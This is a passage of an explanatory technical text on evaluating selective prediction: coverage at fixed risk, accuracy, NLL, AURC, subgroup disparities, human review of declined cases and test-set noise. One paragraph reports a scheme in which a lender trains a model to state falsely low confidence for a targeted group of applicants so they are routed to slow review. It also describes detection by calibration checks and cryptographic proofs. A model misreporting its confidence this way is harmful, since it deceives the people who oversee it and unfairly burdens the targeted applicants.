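Wieczorek and colleagues report models with nearly equal accuracy but very different coverage. Their method, Variational VQA, learns a mean and a variance for each weight in the network, whereas ordinary training learns a single value. To answer a question, it draws 64 sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities. Its confidence score is the average probability of the chosen answer minus the standard deviation across the 64 draws. A version that uses less compute runs the network once, with every weight set to its mean.

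They compared both versions with AdamW, a standard training method, and with AdamW plus 64 dropout runs per question. They used three models that take images and text: ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3. All figures are averages over three seeds, and the coverages use the best thresholds for the test data. These are the results on VQA v2:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | C@0.5% | C@1% | C@5% |
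|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, AdamW | 69.30% | 0.061 | 5.03% | 10.58% | 36.24% |
| ViLT, mean weights | 69.63% | 0.071 | 6.77% | 13.32% | 37.93% |
| ViLT, AdamW with dropout | 69.66% | 0.019 | 10.44% | 16.63% | 38.49% |
| ViLT, Variational VQA | 69.71% | 0.019 | 13.81% | 19.68% | 39.53% |
| BEiT-3 base, AdamW | 73.60% | 0.041 | 10.35% | 18.55% | 47.93% |
| BEiT-3 base, mean weights | 73.84% | 0.039 | 14.08% | 21.98% | 49.57% |
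| BEiT-3 base, AdamW with dropout | 73.46% | 0.019 | 13.07% | 20.11% | 47.49% |
| BEiT-3 base, Variational VQA | 73.79% | 0.018 | 18.10% | 24.66% | 49.76% |
| BEiT-3 large, AdamW | 78.59% | 0.039 | 21.63% | 32.15% | 63.19% |
| BEiT-3 large, mean weights | 78.96% | 0.035 | 25.32% | 35.35% | 64.83% |
| BEiT-3 large, AdamW with dropout | 78.41% | 0.018 | 25.28% | 34.52% | 63.00% |
| BEiT-3 large, Variational VQA | 78.89% | 0.018 | 28.13% | 37.05% | 64.68% |

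A comparison by accuracy alone would have missed most of the benefit of the full variational method. For each model, the four accuracies are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, but the full variational method's C@1% is higher than AdamW's by 9.1 points on ViLT, 6.1 on BEiT-3 base and 4.9 on BEiT-3 large.

Calibration error is not a substitute for coverage either. On ViLT, the mean weights have a worse calibration error than AdamW but a better C@1%. AdamW with dropout and Variational VQA have the same calibration error, yet their C@1% differs by three points. Variational VQA's calibration error uses the plain average probability, because subtracting the standard deviation makes the model underconfident. The subtraction still improves ranking, raising C@1% from 36.00% to 37.05% on BEiT-3 large.

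The results on NLVR2 are less consistent. In this smaller dataset, the model has to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | C@0.5% | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3 base, AdamW | 83.45% | 0.059 | 6.42% | 11.61% | 54.79% |
| BEiT-3 base, mean weights | 83.28% | 0.058 | 5.15% | 15.58% | 55.66% |
| BEiT-3 base, AdamW with dropout | 83.18% | 0.016 | 9.98% | 15.99% | 55.43% |
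| BEiT-3 base, Variational VQA | 83.11% | 0.031 | 15.42% | 23.36% | 57.16% |
| BEiT-3 large, AdamW | 88.34% | 0.041 | 16.53% | 41.14% | 78.53% |
| BEiT-3 large, mean weights | 88.83% | 0.062 | 17.15% | 31.07% | 80.17% |
| BEiT-3 large, AdamW with dropout | 88.11% | 0.017 | 33.21% | 44.69% | 76.99% |
| BEiT-3 large, Variational VQA | 89.26% | 0.029 | 32.89% | 49.24% | 82.11% |

On BEiT-3 base, the full variational method has the lowest accuracy of the four methods but doubles AdamW's C@1%. On BEiT-3 large, using the mean weights instead of AdamW raises accuracy by half a point and C@5% by 1.6 points, but lowers C@1% from 41.14% to 31.07%. Someone who looked only at accuracy and C@5% would choose the mean weights and lose ten points of coverage at 1% risk.

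That drop at 1% risk may be partly due to chance. C@0.5% rose slightly, and Wieczorek and colleagues warn that results at very low risk levels become noisy, especially on small datasets. The full method's gains on VQA v2 are better evidence because they appear on all three models and at all three risk levels.

A model with clearly higher accuracy may still have lower coverage at low risk. On VQA v2, an ensemble of three BEiT-3 base models trained with AdamW had an accuracy of 74.70%, compared with 73.79% for a single variational model. The ensemble also had a higher C@5%, at 51.33% against 49.76%, but its C@1% was lower, at 23.66% against 24.66%.

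The measures can also reach their best values at different stages of the same training run. Wieczorek and colleagues found that coverage at low risk begins to decline first, then coverage at higher risk, and accuracy last. When training stopped at the best accuracy or validation loss, the network had often already lost some coverage at low risk. They therefore stopped training when the average of C@1% to C@5% on validation data was highest.

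### Accuracy, NLL and coverage in one comparison

Wieczorek and colleagues did not report NLL. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) report coverage, accuracy and NLL for versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, in *Torch-Uncertainty*, their paper on the TorchUncertainty library. They tested on 99% of the ImageNet validation images and used the rest to monitor training.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | C@5% | AURC |
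|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.67% | 0.71 | 64.15% | 5.00% |
| Single model, temperature scaling | 80.67% | 0.71 | 64.20% | 4.99% |
| Ensemble of three models | 82.19% | 0.65 | 67.58% | 4.44% |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 82.19% | 0.65 | 67.92% | 4.41% |
| Packed ensemble | 79.23% | 0.78 | 62.01% | 5.48% |
| MIMO | 80.59% | 0.72 | 65.67% | 4.84% |

On every measure, the ensemble of three models is better than the single model, and the packed ensemble, which fits several small networks into one, is worse. C@5% therefore gives the same order as accuracy and NLL in both comparisons.

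MIMO, which trains one network to make several predictions at once, has slightly worse accuracy and NLL than the single model. But its coverage at 5% risk is 1.5 percentage points higher, which means it can answer about 750 more images. MIMO also does better on AURC and risk at 80% coverage, so its advantage is not limited to one threshold. Lafage and colleagues give no spread over training runs for this comparison, so a different seed might change the order.

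The formula that links AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC can help show whether extra coverage comes from higher accuracy or better ranking. Applying it to the AUGRCs that Lafage and colleagues report gives an AUROC of about 0.870 for the single model, 0.872 for the ensemble of three and 0.877 for MIMO. The ensemble's extra coverage therefore comes mostly from its higher accuracy, while MIMO's comes from better ranking.

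Lafage and colleagues also compared seven methods for labelling every pixel in driving scenes, averaging results over three runs. C@5% and accuracy rank the methods in the same order. But the single network is right on 93.59% of pixels, so C@5% is a weak test of how well confidence ranks the predictions. The ensemble had the best coverage even though its calibration error was about three times that of the single network.

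### How to read agreement and disagreement

The table lists likely explanations when one model is compared with another and the differences are larger than the variation between training runs.

| Accuracy | NLL | C@$r$ | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Better answers, possibly without better ranking | AUROC, or C@$r$ at a stricter risk level |
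| Same | Worse | Better | Better ranking but poorer calibration | NLL after recalibration |
| Same | Better | Same | Better calibration, or more probability on the true answer when the top answer is wrong | Calibration error |
| Same | Better | Worse | Tied scores after recalibration, or more errors among the most confident answers | Number of ties, and the left part of the curve |
| Same | Same | Better | Better ranking near the chosen risk level | C@$r$ at neighbouring risk levels |
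| Better | Better | Worse | Better answers overall, but more very confident errors | The individual errors above the threshold |

In the second row, recalibration shows whether the poor NLL is easy to fix. Dividing model 2's logits by 2.7 was enough to give it a better NLL than model 1 without reducing its coverage. If NLL stays worse after recalibration, the model probably separates right from wrong answers less well than the other model across all cases, even though it does better among the most confident ones.

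The best choice in the last row depends on what happens to declined cases. If the model must answer everything, higher accuracy matters more than coverage at a strict risk level. If a person handles the declined cases and accepted errors are costly, the less accurate model may be better.

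## What a coverage figure leaves out

Suppose a model has a C@1% of 60%, measured on enough cases that sampling error is negligible. A user then knows how many cases the model can answer and how many of those answers will be wrong, but not whose cases it answers, how valuable the answers are, how much harm the errors do, or what happens to the other 40% of cases.

### Risk and coverage in subgroups

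The table splits such a model's results between a large group and a small one.

| Group | Cases | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 5,700 | 30 | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| B | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Both | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 60.0% | 1.0% |

People in group B get an answer less than half as often as people in group A, and their answers are wrong 19 times as often. The overall risk doesn't show this because it weights each group by its share of the answered cases. A group that receives a share $s$ of the answers can have a risk as high as $r/s$ while the overall risk stays at $r$. Group B receives 5% of the answers, so its risk could reach 20%.

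In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether abstention widens accuracy gaps between groups. They chose five datasets on which earlier work had found that models relied on misleading clues. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and a model can use gender as a clue because blond hair is correlated with being female in the data. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures and tend to be the group with the lowest accuracy. Jones and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers, applied the same abstention threshold to every group and plotted each group's accuracy against overall coverage.

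Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage often did not share in the gain:

- On CelebA, its accuracy fell.
- On three datasets, its accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others.
- On MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, it rose slowly. Between full and 50% coverage, the worst group's error rate fell from 35% to 25%, while the next-worst group's fell from 23% to 5%.

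One of the three mixed results came from detecting fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. The model does worst on patients who have the fluid but no tube or other device, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues explain these results by putting a minus sign on the confidence score of each wrong answer. Abstaining removes the cases whose scores are closest to zero. If these signed scores follow a bell curve within a group, abstaining raises the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. For example, if the curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 84% at full coverage and 96% after the model declines every case with a confidence below 1. If the mean is −0.25 instead, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

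Even when abstention helps every group, it can help some much more than others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random across groups. Suppose the model in the table is right on 90% of group A and 70% of group B at full coverage. Across both groups, it accepts 67.5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. If those percentages applied to each group, group B would have a coverage of 49% and a risk of 3.1%, instead of its actual 30% and 10%. On the real datasets, the models did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group.

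Because Jones and colleagues picked datasets with known misleading clues, their results show that abstention can widen gaps between groups but not how often it does. They also found a partial remedy, which is to train the model to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. This made accuracy at full coverage much more equal across groups, and abstention then helped the worst group about as much as the reference did. This training requires group labels for the training data, which developers don't always have.

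Groups can also differ in coverage alone. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be minorities. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer questions. When the models answered 80% of cases overall, they abstained on 19–22% of cases in every gender category, but on 15–18% for school years 5–8 and 22–29% for years 9–11. The study does not call this unfair, because it finds no group that the models decline more often than the group's difficulty warrants. A school that wants equal coverage across years would still need separate thresholds.

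### Controlling risk in every group

A separate threshold for each group can keep every group's risk below the limit, but it does not equalise coverage and may make it more unequal. In the table, bringing group B's risk down to 1% would mean declining even more of its cases.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, divided the science questions of ARC-Challenge into easy, medium and hard groups and required statistical evidence that the risk was at most 10% in every group. Coverage fell from 84.9% with one threshold to 47.8% for the small language model Qwen3-4B, and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this loss occurred because the method was conservative, since Qwen3-4B's actual risk fell to 1.8%, far below the limit. The groups were levels of difficulty, so the experiment does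 not show how much coverage would be lost with groups of people.

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, applied group thresholds to 13,859 values that a language model had extracted from 800 receipts, grouping the values by how clearly each could be matched to a place on the receipt. Only 49% of the values were correct. With a 10% risk limit guaranteed for each group, coverage was 17.1% under the unrealistic assumption that errors on the same receipt are independent, and 6.0% without it. Group thresholds beat a single threshold on this data, but not on values that other language models extracted from the same receipts. A single threshold did better on easier documents.

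### Which cases the model answers

Coverage also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. For example, a model with a fixed threshold might answer 90% of easy questions, with 0.5% errors, but only 20% of hard questions, with 5% errors.

| Share of easy questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 34% | 2.6% |

A published figure of 76% coverage would therefore mislead a user whose questions are mostly hard. If the publication gives coverage $\phi_g$ and risk $R_g$ for each type of case, users can work out the result for their own mix. With a share $\pi_g$ of each type,

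$$\phi = \sum_g \pi_g \phi_g, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_g \pi_g \phi_g R_g}{\sum_g \pi_g \phi_g}.$$

This assumes that the model does as well on the user's easy and hard questions as on those in the test set.

Salem and colleagues set a threshold for a 10% risk limit on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B's overall risk exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix of difficulty stayed the same. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which makes the threshold especially vulnerable to a change in the mix. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence, risk still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the rate to 2% or less under both definitions.

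Coverage also counts every case equally. Suppose a radiologist needs one minute for each of 700 clear scans and ten minutes for each of 300 difficult ones, or 3,700 minutes in all. A model that answers 600 clear scans has 60% coverage and saves 600 minutes. A model that answers 400 clear and 100 difficult scans has 50% coverage but saves 1,400 minutes. If the goal is to save time, a better measure is the share of minutes saved, which is 16% for the first model and 38% for the second.

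### How bad the errors are

Error rate gives every error the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose two models each answer on 1,000 scans and make ten errors. The first model's errors are all false alarms, and the second's are all missed tumours. Both have a selective risk of 1%. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed tumour a loss of 50, the average loss per answer is 0.01 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

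Severity also changes which cases a model should decline. Suppose a model classifies one scan with a 1% chance of a tumour as healthy, and another with an 80% chance as a tumour. The first answer is much more likely to be right. But if a missed tumour has a loss of 50 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the first answer has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the second has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A model that ranks cases by their highest class probability would decline the second scan before the first, even though answering the first is riskier.

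Selective risk can take this into account, since Abdaljalil and colleagues, among others, define it for any non-negative loss, but the weights are hard to agree on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a legal analysis of AI-assisted decisions in the United Kingdom, discusses consumer credit, where a loan to someone who defaults harms the lender and a wrong refusal harms the applicant. When people cannot agree on weights, an evaluation can report the rate of each serious kind of error separately.

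### What happens to declined cases

C@$r$ treats a declined case as if it disappeared, but usually someone still has to decide it. If that person or system is wrong on a share $H$ of the declined cases, the error rate of the whole process is

$$\phi R + (1-\phi)H.$$

The overall error rate depends partly on how well people handle the cases the model declines. Suppose people are wrong on 5% of all cases, and a model handles 60% of them with a selective risk of 1%. If people are also wrong on 5% of the declined cases, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%. But the model declines the cases it finds harder, and people may find them harder too. If people are wrong on 10% of those, the overall rate is 4.6%, close to the 5% for people working alone. A model with lower coverage could produce a lower overall error rate if people handle the cases it declines well.

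Human review may not be more accurate than the model. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a reviewer predicting whether someone will default or reoffend has no better access to the future than the model does. Review also takes longer, and outcomes can vary between loan officers. Groups with thin or incomplete credit histories are likely to get more uncertain predictions, so the delays and inconsistency can fall mostly on them. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold for sending cases to review could therefore amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though it is formally neutral.

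They prefer to show the reviewer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, which they consider easier to defend legally. Whether this improves decisions is unclear, because people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. Their case studies are hypothetical and do not measure outcomes.

An institution could also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows how a lender could train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group of applicants while still predicting their outcomes correctly. The lender could then send them through a long review and blame uncertainty. The model's accuracy would look normal, and a coverage figure for all applicants would not reveal who was affected. Rabanser proposes checking calibration on a reference dataset, because the model's accuracy on the targeted cases would be much higher than its stated confidence, and using cryptographic proofs that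 the confidence scores come from the deployed model.

### Why coverage is low

A low C@$r$ does not show what a developer should fix. Rabanser and Papernot approach this question through the selective classification gap, the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the model's at the same coverage. For a model with accuracy $a$ at full coverage, the gap at coverage $c$ is

$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \bigl(1 - R(c)\bigr).$$

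Ranking A of the 20 predictions has a gap of 10 percentage points at 50% coverage and no gap at 90%. The excess AURC is the area of this gap over all coverages.

Rabanser and Papernot name five sources of the gap:

- Irreducible label uncertainty: the input does not determine the answer, so even the best possible model is sometimes wrong.
- Approximation error: the model is too limited to learn the best possible rule.
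- Ranking error: the score places cases with a low chance of being right above cases with a higher one.
- Statistical noise: a finite test set gives an inexact estimate of the gap. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
- Implementation and shift: training stops short of the best solution, or the test data differ from the training data.

They say the gap is at most the sum of five terms, one for each source. The terms overlap, and a more capable model often ranks better too, so they are not separate shares of the gap. The bound can also fail with the printed formula for approximation error. Suppose the true answer is "yes" in 10% of cases, unpredictably, and the model always answers "yes". At 10% coverage, the oracle has 100% accuracy and the model has 10%, a gap of 90 points. The formula gives an approximation error of zero, and the terms for label uncertainty and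 ranking add up to only 10 points.

The first step of their proof contains a split that is exact. Let $b(c)$ be the accuracy the model would have if it accepted the share $c$ of cases with the highest true chance of being right. Then

$$\Delta(c) = \left[\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - b(c)\right] + \bigl[b(c) - (1 - R(c))\bigr].$$

A better score could remove the second bracket, the ranking error, but no score based on the input can remove the first. Suppose a model is certain to be right on 80% of cases and has an even chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. The oracle's C@1% is 90.9%. Even the best possible score cannot separate the right even-chance answers from the wrong ones, so its C@1% is only 81.6%. A developer who compared the model with the oracle would attribute the gap of about nine points to a poor score, although no score based on the input could close it.

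Rabanser and Papernot varied one source at a time as far as possible. To study approximation error, they trained networks of different sizes on the same data. On CIFAR-100, the gap area was 0.086 for a small network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the larger WideResNet-50. To study label uncertainty, they added noise to artificial data and compared photographs on which human labellers disagreed to different degrees. More noise widened the gap. To study shift, they tested a network on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, which raised the gap area from 0.004 to as much as 0.106.

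A smaller set of tests used Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the gap area fell from 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. But accuracy also rose, from 59.6% to 74.5%. Normalised AURC, which adjusts for differences in accuracy, works out at 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger, so the larger model's confidence score was no better at ranking its answers.

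For the smaller model, the gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random score's gap area is at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's score was little better than random. This does not prove that label uncertainty was the cause, because Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by agreement between people and language models. The noisiest quarter may therefore include questions with clear answers that models find hard.

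### Why rescaling the scores cannot close the gap

A monotone rescaling of the confidence scores that creates no ties leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Accuracy also stays the same, so the oracle curve and the gap between the two curves do too.

Temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two classes, but it cut the gap area of the small CIFAR-100 network only from 0.086 to 0.085, while calibration error fell from 0.142 to 0.008. Averaging five networks cut the gap area to 0.065. That improvement may not come from better ranking alone, because averaging also changes some answers.

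Rabanser and Papernot suggest a test for remaining ranking error. A developer trains a small second network to predict the model's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts them better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score lacks. During training on CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew considerably when the score was the highest class probability but stayed near zero for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 it stayed near zero for every method.

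### Lack of knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has no single clear answer (aleatoric uncertainty). High coverage at low risk does not show that a model can tell the two apart.

Suppose a model gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each on two photographs. One shows an object that half of people call a cup and half call a mug. The other shows a bird that any expert would recognise, but the model was trained on too few examples to choose between two species. Both answers have an even chance of being wrong, so a perfect confidence score for selective prediction would rank them equally. If the model declines both, being able to distinguish ambiguity from lack of training does not improve its risk-coverage curve.

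The reason a model abstains affects what should happen next. An expert can identify the bird, and more training pictures might allow the model to do so too. Neither would help with the cup, where the user needs to say what counts as a mug or accept both answers. Testing whether a model can tell these cases apart requires more than a single correct label for each case. For example, researchers can ask several people to label each declined case and check whether the model's stated reason for abstaining predicts where they disagree.

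## How far the numbers move: test-set size, label errors and training seeds

A coverage figure at a strict risk level usually depends on very few errors. If a model answers a share $C$ of $n$ test cases at a selective risk of $r$, about $n \times C \times r$ of its answers are wrong. With 1,000 cases, 20% coverage and 1% risk, that is two errors among 200 answers. One more error would raise the risk to 1.5%, and getting back to 1% would require a stricter threshold.

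### Counting the permitted errors

If a model makes two errors in 200 answers, the exact 95% binomial interval for its true risk runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The interval excludes error rates so low that two or more errors would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that two or fewer errors would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The table gives the same interval for larger test sets, with 20% coverage and a measured risk of 1%.

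| Test cases | Answers | Errors | 95% interval for the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

These intervals assume a threshold chosen without the test data. C@$r$ uses the threshold that works best on the test data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Finding no errors in a small number of answers is only weak evidence that a model's risk is low. The model needs about 300 answers without an error before we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a true risk of 1% or more.

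The visual question answering results of Whitehead and colleagues are much more reliable than most because their final test split has 106,338 questions. CLIP-ViL with the trained selector answered 15.66% of them at 1% risk, or about 16,650 questions. The lost credit on those answers adds up to about 167 errors, which would put the true risk between roughly 0.9% and 1.2%.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stated a confidence with each answer, on 300 questions about short videos. At the strictest threshold in the results table, the model answered 52 questions and got one wrong, a risk of 1.9%. The exact interval runs from 0.05% to 10%, and a second error would have doubled the risk to 3.8%. The 52 answers are just above the minimum of 50, below which Ortiz omits risk estimates as too noisy to interpret.

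The less strict points in that study are uncertain too. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6 and kept the threshold at 0.71, the risk went from 9.4% (18 errors in 191 answers) to 9.3% (15 in 161). The interval for the first figure runs from roughly 6% to 14%, so there are too few answers to show that the risk stayed the same to within a point or two. An early trial of the software on 50 random questions gave an accuracy of 64%, compared with 76% on the questions the model answered in the main experiment. A sample of 50 can easily produce a gap of that size by chance.

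### How one error can move the threshold

How much one more confident error lowers C@$r$ depends on how steeply the risk-coverage curve rises. C@$r$ is the last position where the running total introduced earlier ($1-r$ added per wrong answer, $r$ subtracted per right one) is zero or less. Changing one confident answer from right to wrong raises the total by 1 from that position onward.

Let $q$ be the error rate of the cases close to the threshold, as opposed to the average over all accepted cases. Each of these cases adds $q - r$ to the total on average, so the model has to give up about

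$$\frac{1}{q - r}$$

answers to get back to zero. At a risk level of 1%, this is 25 answers if the cases near the threshold have an error rate of 5%, 100 answers if they have an error rate of 2%, and 500 if they have an error rate of 1.2%. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the same single error therefore costs 2.5, 10 or 50 percentage points of coverage. The curve is flat when $q$ is close to $r$, and that is when C@$r$ is least stable.

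Whitehead and colleagues report enough to estimate $q$ for one of their models, VisualBERT with the selector. Its C@1% is 10.67%. At a slightly looser threshold, its coverage was 2.79 points higher and its risk was 1.22%. The additional answers must therefore have had an error rate of about 2.1%, so one more confident error would reduce the number of questions the model can answer at 1% risk by about 94. That is 0.09 percentage points of coverage on their test split, but it would be more than nine points on a test set of 1,000 questions.

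The same reasoning gives an approximate standard deviation for C@$r$ over repeated test sets of the same size:

$$\text{SD}(\text{C@}r) \approx \frac{\sqrt{C\, r(1-r)/n}}{|q - r|}.$$

With 20% coverage, a risk level of 1% and $q$ = 3%, the standard deviation of C@$r$ is 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 0.7 points for 100,000. The formula is reliable only with at least a few dozen permitted errors. With two or three, C@$r$ jumps between distant values, and no single standard deviation describes it well.

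### Why the maximum is too optimistic

C@$r$ measured on test data also tends to be too high. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of cases and its confidence score is unrelated to its errors, its true risk is 2% at every coverage, so its true C@1% is zero. But on a test set of 1,000 cases, its measured C@1% is about 16% on average, and it is 10% or more nearly half the time.

The high figures occur when the top of the list happens to contain few errors. There is a 13% chance that the first 100 answers contain no errors and a 27% chance that they contain exactly one, and either result satisfies the limit. C@1% is set by the furthest position in the list at which the error rate so far is still within the limit. On average, that position is about 160 answers into the list, and it barely depends on the size of the test set. On 10,000 cases, the same useless score would therefore get a C@1% of about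 1.6%.

With a useful score, the bias comes from thresholds just past the point where the true risk crosses 1%. A threshold with a true risk of 1.1% or 1.2% has a fair chance of a measured risk below 1%, and the reported coverage is that of the loosest threshold that passes. A stricter threshold that fails by chance does not offset this, because its failure has no effect if any looser threshold passes. A flatter curve has more thresholds with a true risk just above the limit, so the bias can favour a method whose curve is flat there over one whose curve rises steeply.

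If the search underestimates risk, the chosen threshold should produce a higher risk on new data. Whitehead and colleagues chose thresholds for VisualBERT on 21,878 validation questions and applied them to the test split. With a 1% target, the test risk was 1.11% for the highest class probability and 1.22% for the selector. Both exceed the target, as expected, but the standard error with about 3,000 accepted validation questions is nearly 0.2 points, so chance could explain the excess. With a 20% target, the test risk was slightly below the target for both. Choosing a threshold on separate data, with or without a certified bound on the risk, removes the bias from the reported figure.

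### Wrong labels put a floor under the measured risk

The measured risk also depends on who or what decides that an answer is wrong. Suppose the labels mark a share $\varepsilon$ of right answers as wrong and a share $\delta$ of wrong answers as right, at every level of confidence. A true risk of $R$ then appears as

$$R_{\text{measured}} = (1-R)\,\varepsilon + R\,(1-\delta).$$

A perfect model has $R = 0$ and a measured risk of $\varepsilon$. If 2% of its right answers count as wrong, its measured risk is about 2% at every coverage, and no confidence score can lower it. Like the classifier with the useless score, this model gets a C@1% above zero only by luck, averaging 16% with 1,000 cases and 1.6% with 10,000.

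At strict risk levels, marking right answers wrong affects the measured risk far more than marking wrong answers right, because nearly all accepted answers are right. At a true risk of 1%, mislabeling one right answer in 200 adds half a percentage point to the measured risk, while mislabeling one wrong answer in ten subtracts only a tenth of a point. With that extra half point, a model would need a true risk of about 0.5% to meet a 1% limit. For BEiT-3 base trained with AdamW, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces coverage on VQA v2 from 18.55% to 10.35%.

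Real label errors are probably not spread evenly over confidence levels. A model may be less confident on ambiguous questions, which are also the ones where labels go wrong. The labels on the model's most confident answers therefore need to be checked directly.

Whitehead and colleagues did such a check by hand. They set thresholds to suit a very high penalty for wrong answers and then read every accepted answer that had received no credit. They found four ways in which the scoring had been unfair:

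- The reference answers missed a valid answer.
- The model's answer meant the same as a reference answer but used other words.
- The model gave only part of the right answer.
- The model used the singular where the reference had the plural, or the reverse, and both were acceptable.

About 93% of the answers marked wrong really were wrong, and removing the penalties for the rest did not change the ranking of the confidence-scoring methods for any model. The published figures for CLIP-ViL imply that 4 of 76 supposed errors were unfairly marked wrong when the highest class probability was the confidence score, and 6 of 47 when the selector was used. Six answers out of about 14,000 accepted add only 0.04 percentage points to the risk, so this kind of label error is far too rare to impose a 1% floor on measured risk for VQA v2.

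The selector had the highest share of unfair errors on all four models, between 12% and 15%, compared with 0% to 9% for the other scores. This is probably because a better score puts more genuine errors below the threshold but cannot detect a faulty label on an easy question. Label errors therefore make up a larger share of the measured risk as scores improve.

The hand check did not cover answers with partial credit, which contribute a substantial part of the risk on VQA v2, or answers labeled as right. Checking only supposed errors can lower the measured risk but never raise it. Few of them pass a strict threshold, so reading them all takes little time, but a fair audit also needs a random sample of the accepted answers that counted as right.

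Scoring software can introduce label errors of its own. The first two versions of the paper by Whitehead and colleagues used a software library's default reference answers. The library had replaced some of the human answers that were missing from a fixed vocabulary. The third version recomputed the results with the original human answers.

Small error counts and bad labels together limit how strict a useful risk level can be. Wieczorek and colleagues found that their results were stable only down to a risk of about 0.5%, and reported nothing stricter. They explain that below this level, individual overconfident answers have too much influence, especially on small or poorly curated datasets. They split VQA v2 as Whitehead and colleagues did. On a test split of that size, the lowest C@0.5% in their table, 5%, allows about 27 errors, and the highest, 28%, allows about 150. On the smaller NLVR2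 dataset, they considered a penalty of 100 per wrong answer too noisy for choosing the thresholds for their example pictures, so they used 50.

### How accurately a test set measures AURC

In AURC, an error on the test case with the $k$-th highest confidence has weight $1/k + \dots + 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. Zhou and colleagues studied how closely this weight matches its value in an infinitely large sample, $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with lower confidence.

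In small samples, the formula is biased: it gives too much weight to low-confidence cases and too little to high-confidence ones. In a sample of eight, a case at the 99th percentile should have a weight of 4.6, but Zhou and colleagues' formula for the bias implies that it gets 2.6 on average. With 1,024 cases, the bias at that percentile is negligible.

The random error in the weights lasts longer. Zhou and colleagues show that the mean squared error of a weight is roughly

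$$\frac{G}{n(1-G) + 1}.$$

For 1,000 cases, this implies that the weight is typically off by 0.03 at the median (where the weight is 0.69), 0.3 at the 99th percentile (4.6) and 0.7 at the 99.9th (6.9), so the weights are least accurate for the mistakes that count most.

Zhou and colleagues prove that with $n$ test cases, the estimated AURC approaches the true value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ or faster, provided extremely large losses are rare enough. An ordinary error rate converges at $1/\sqrt{n}$. The difference is small in practice. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases divides $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ by 2.7 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ by 3.2.

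Their experiments used pretrained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of Amazon reviews. They divided each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's AURC with the value for the whole test set. The average error fell steadily as the batches grew. A variant that uses $-\ln(1 - j/(n+1))$ as the weight, where $j$ is the position counted from the bottom, always gives a slightly lower AURC. In theory its weights are less accurate, but in the experiments it came slightly closer to the whole-set value.

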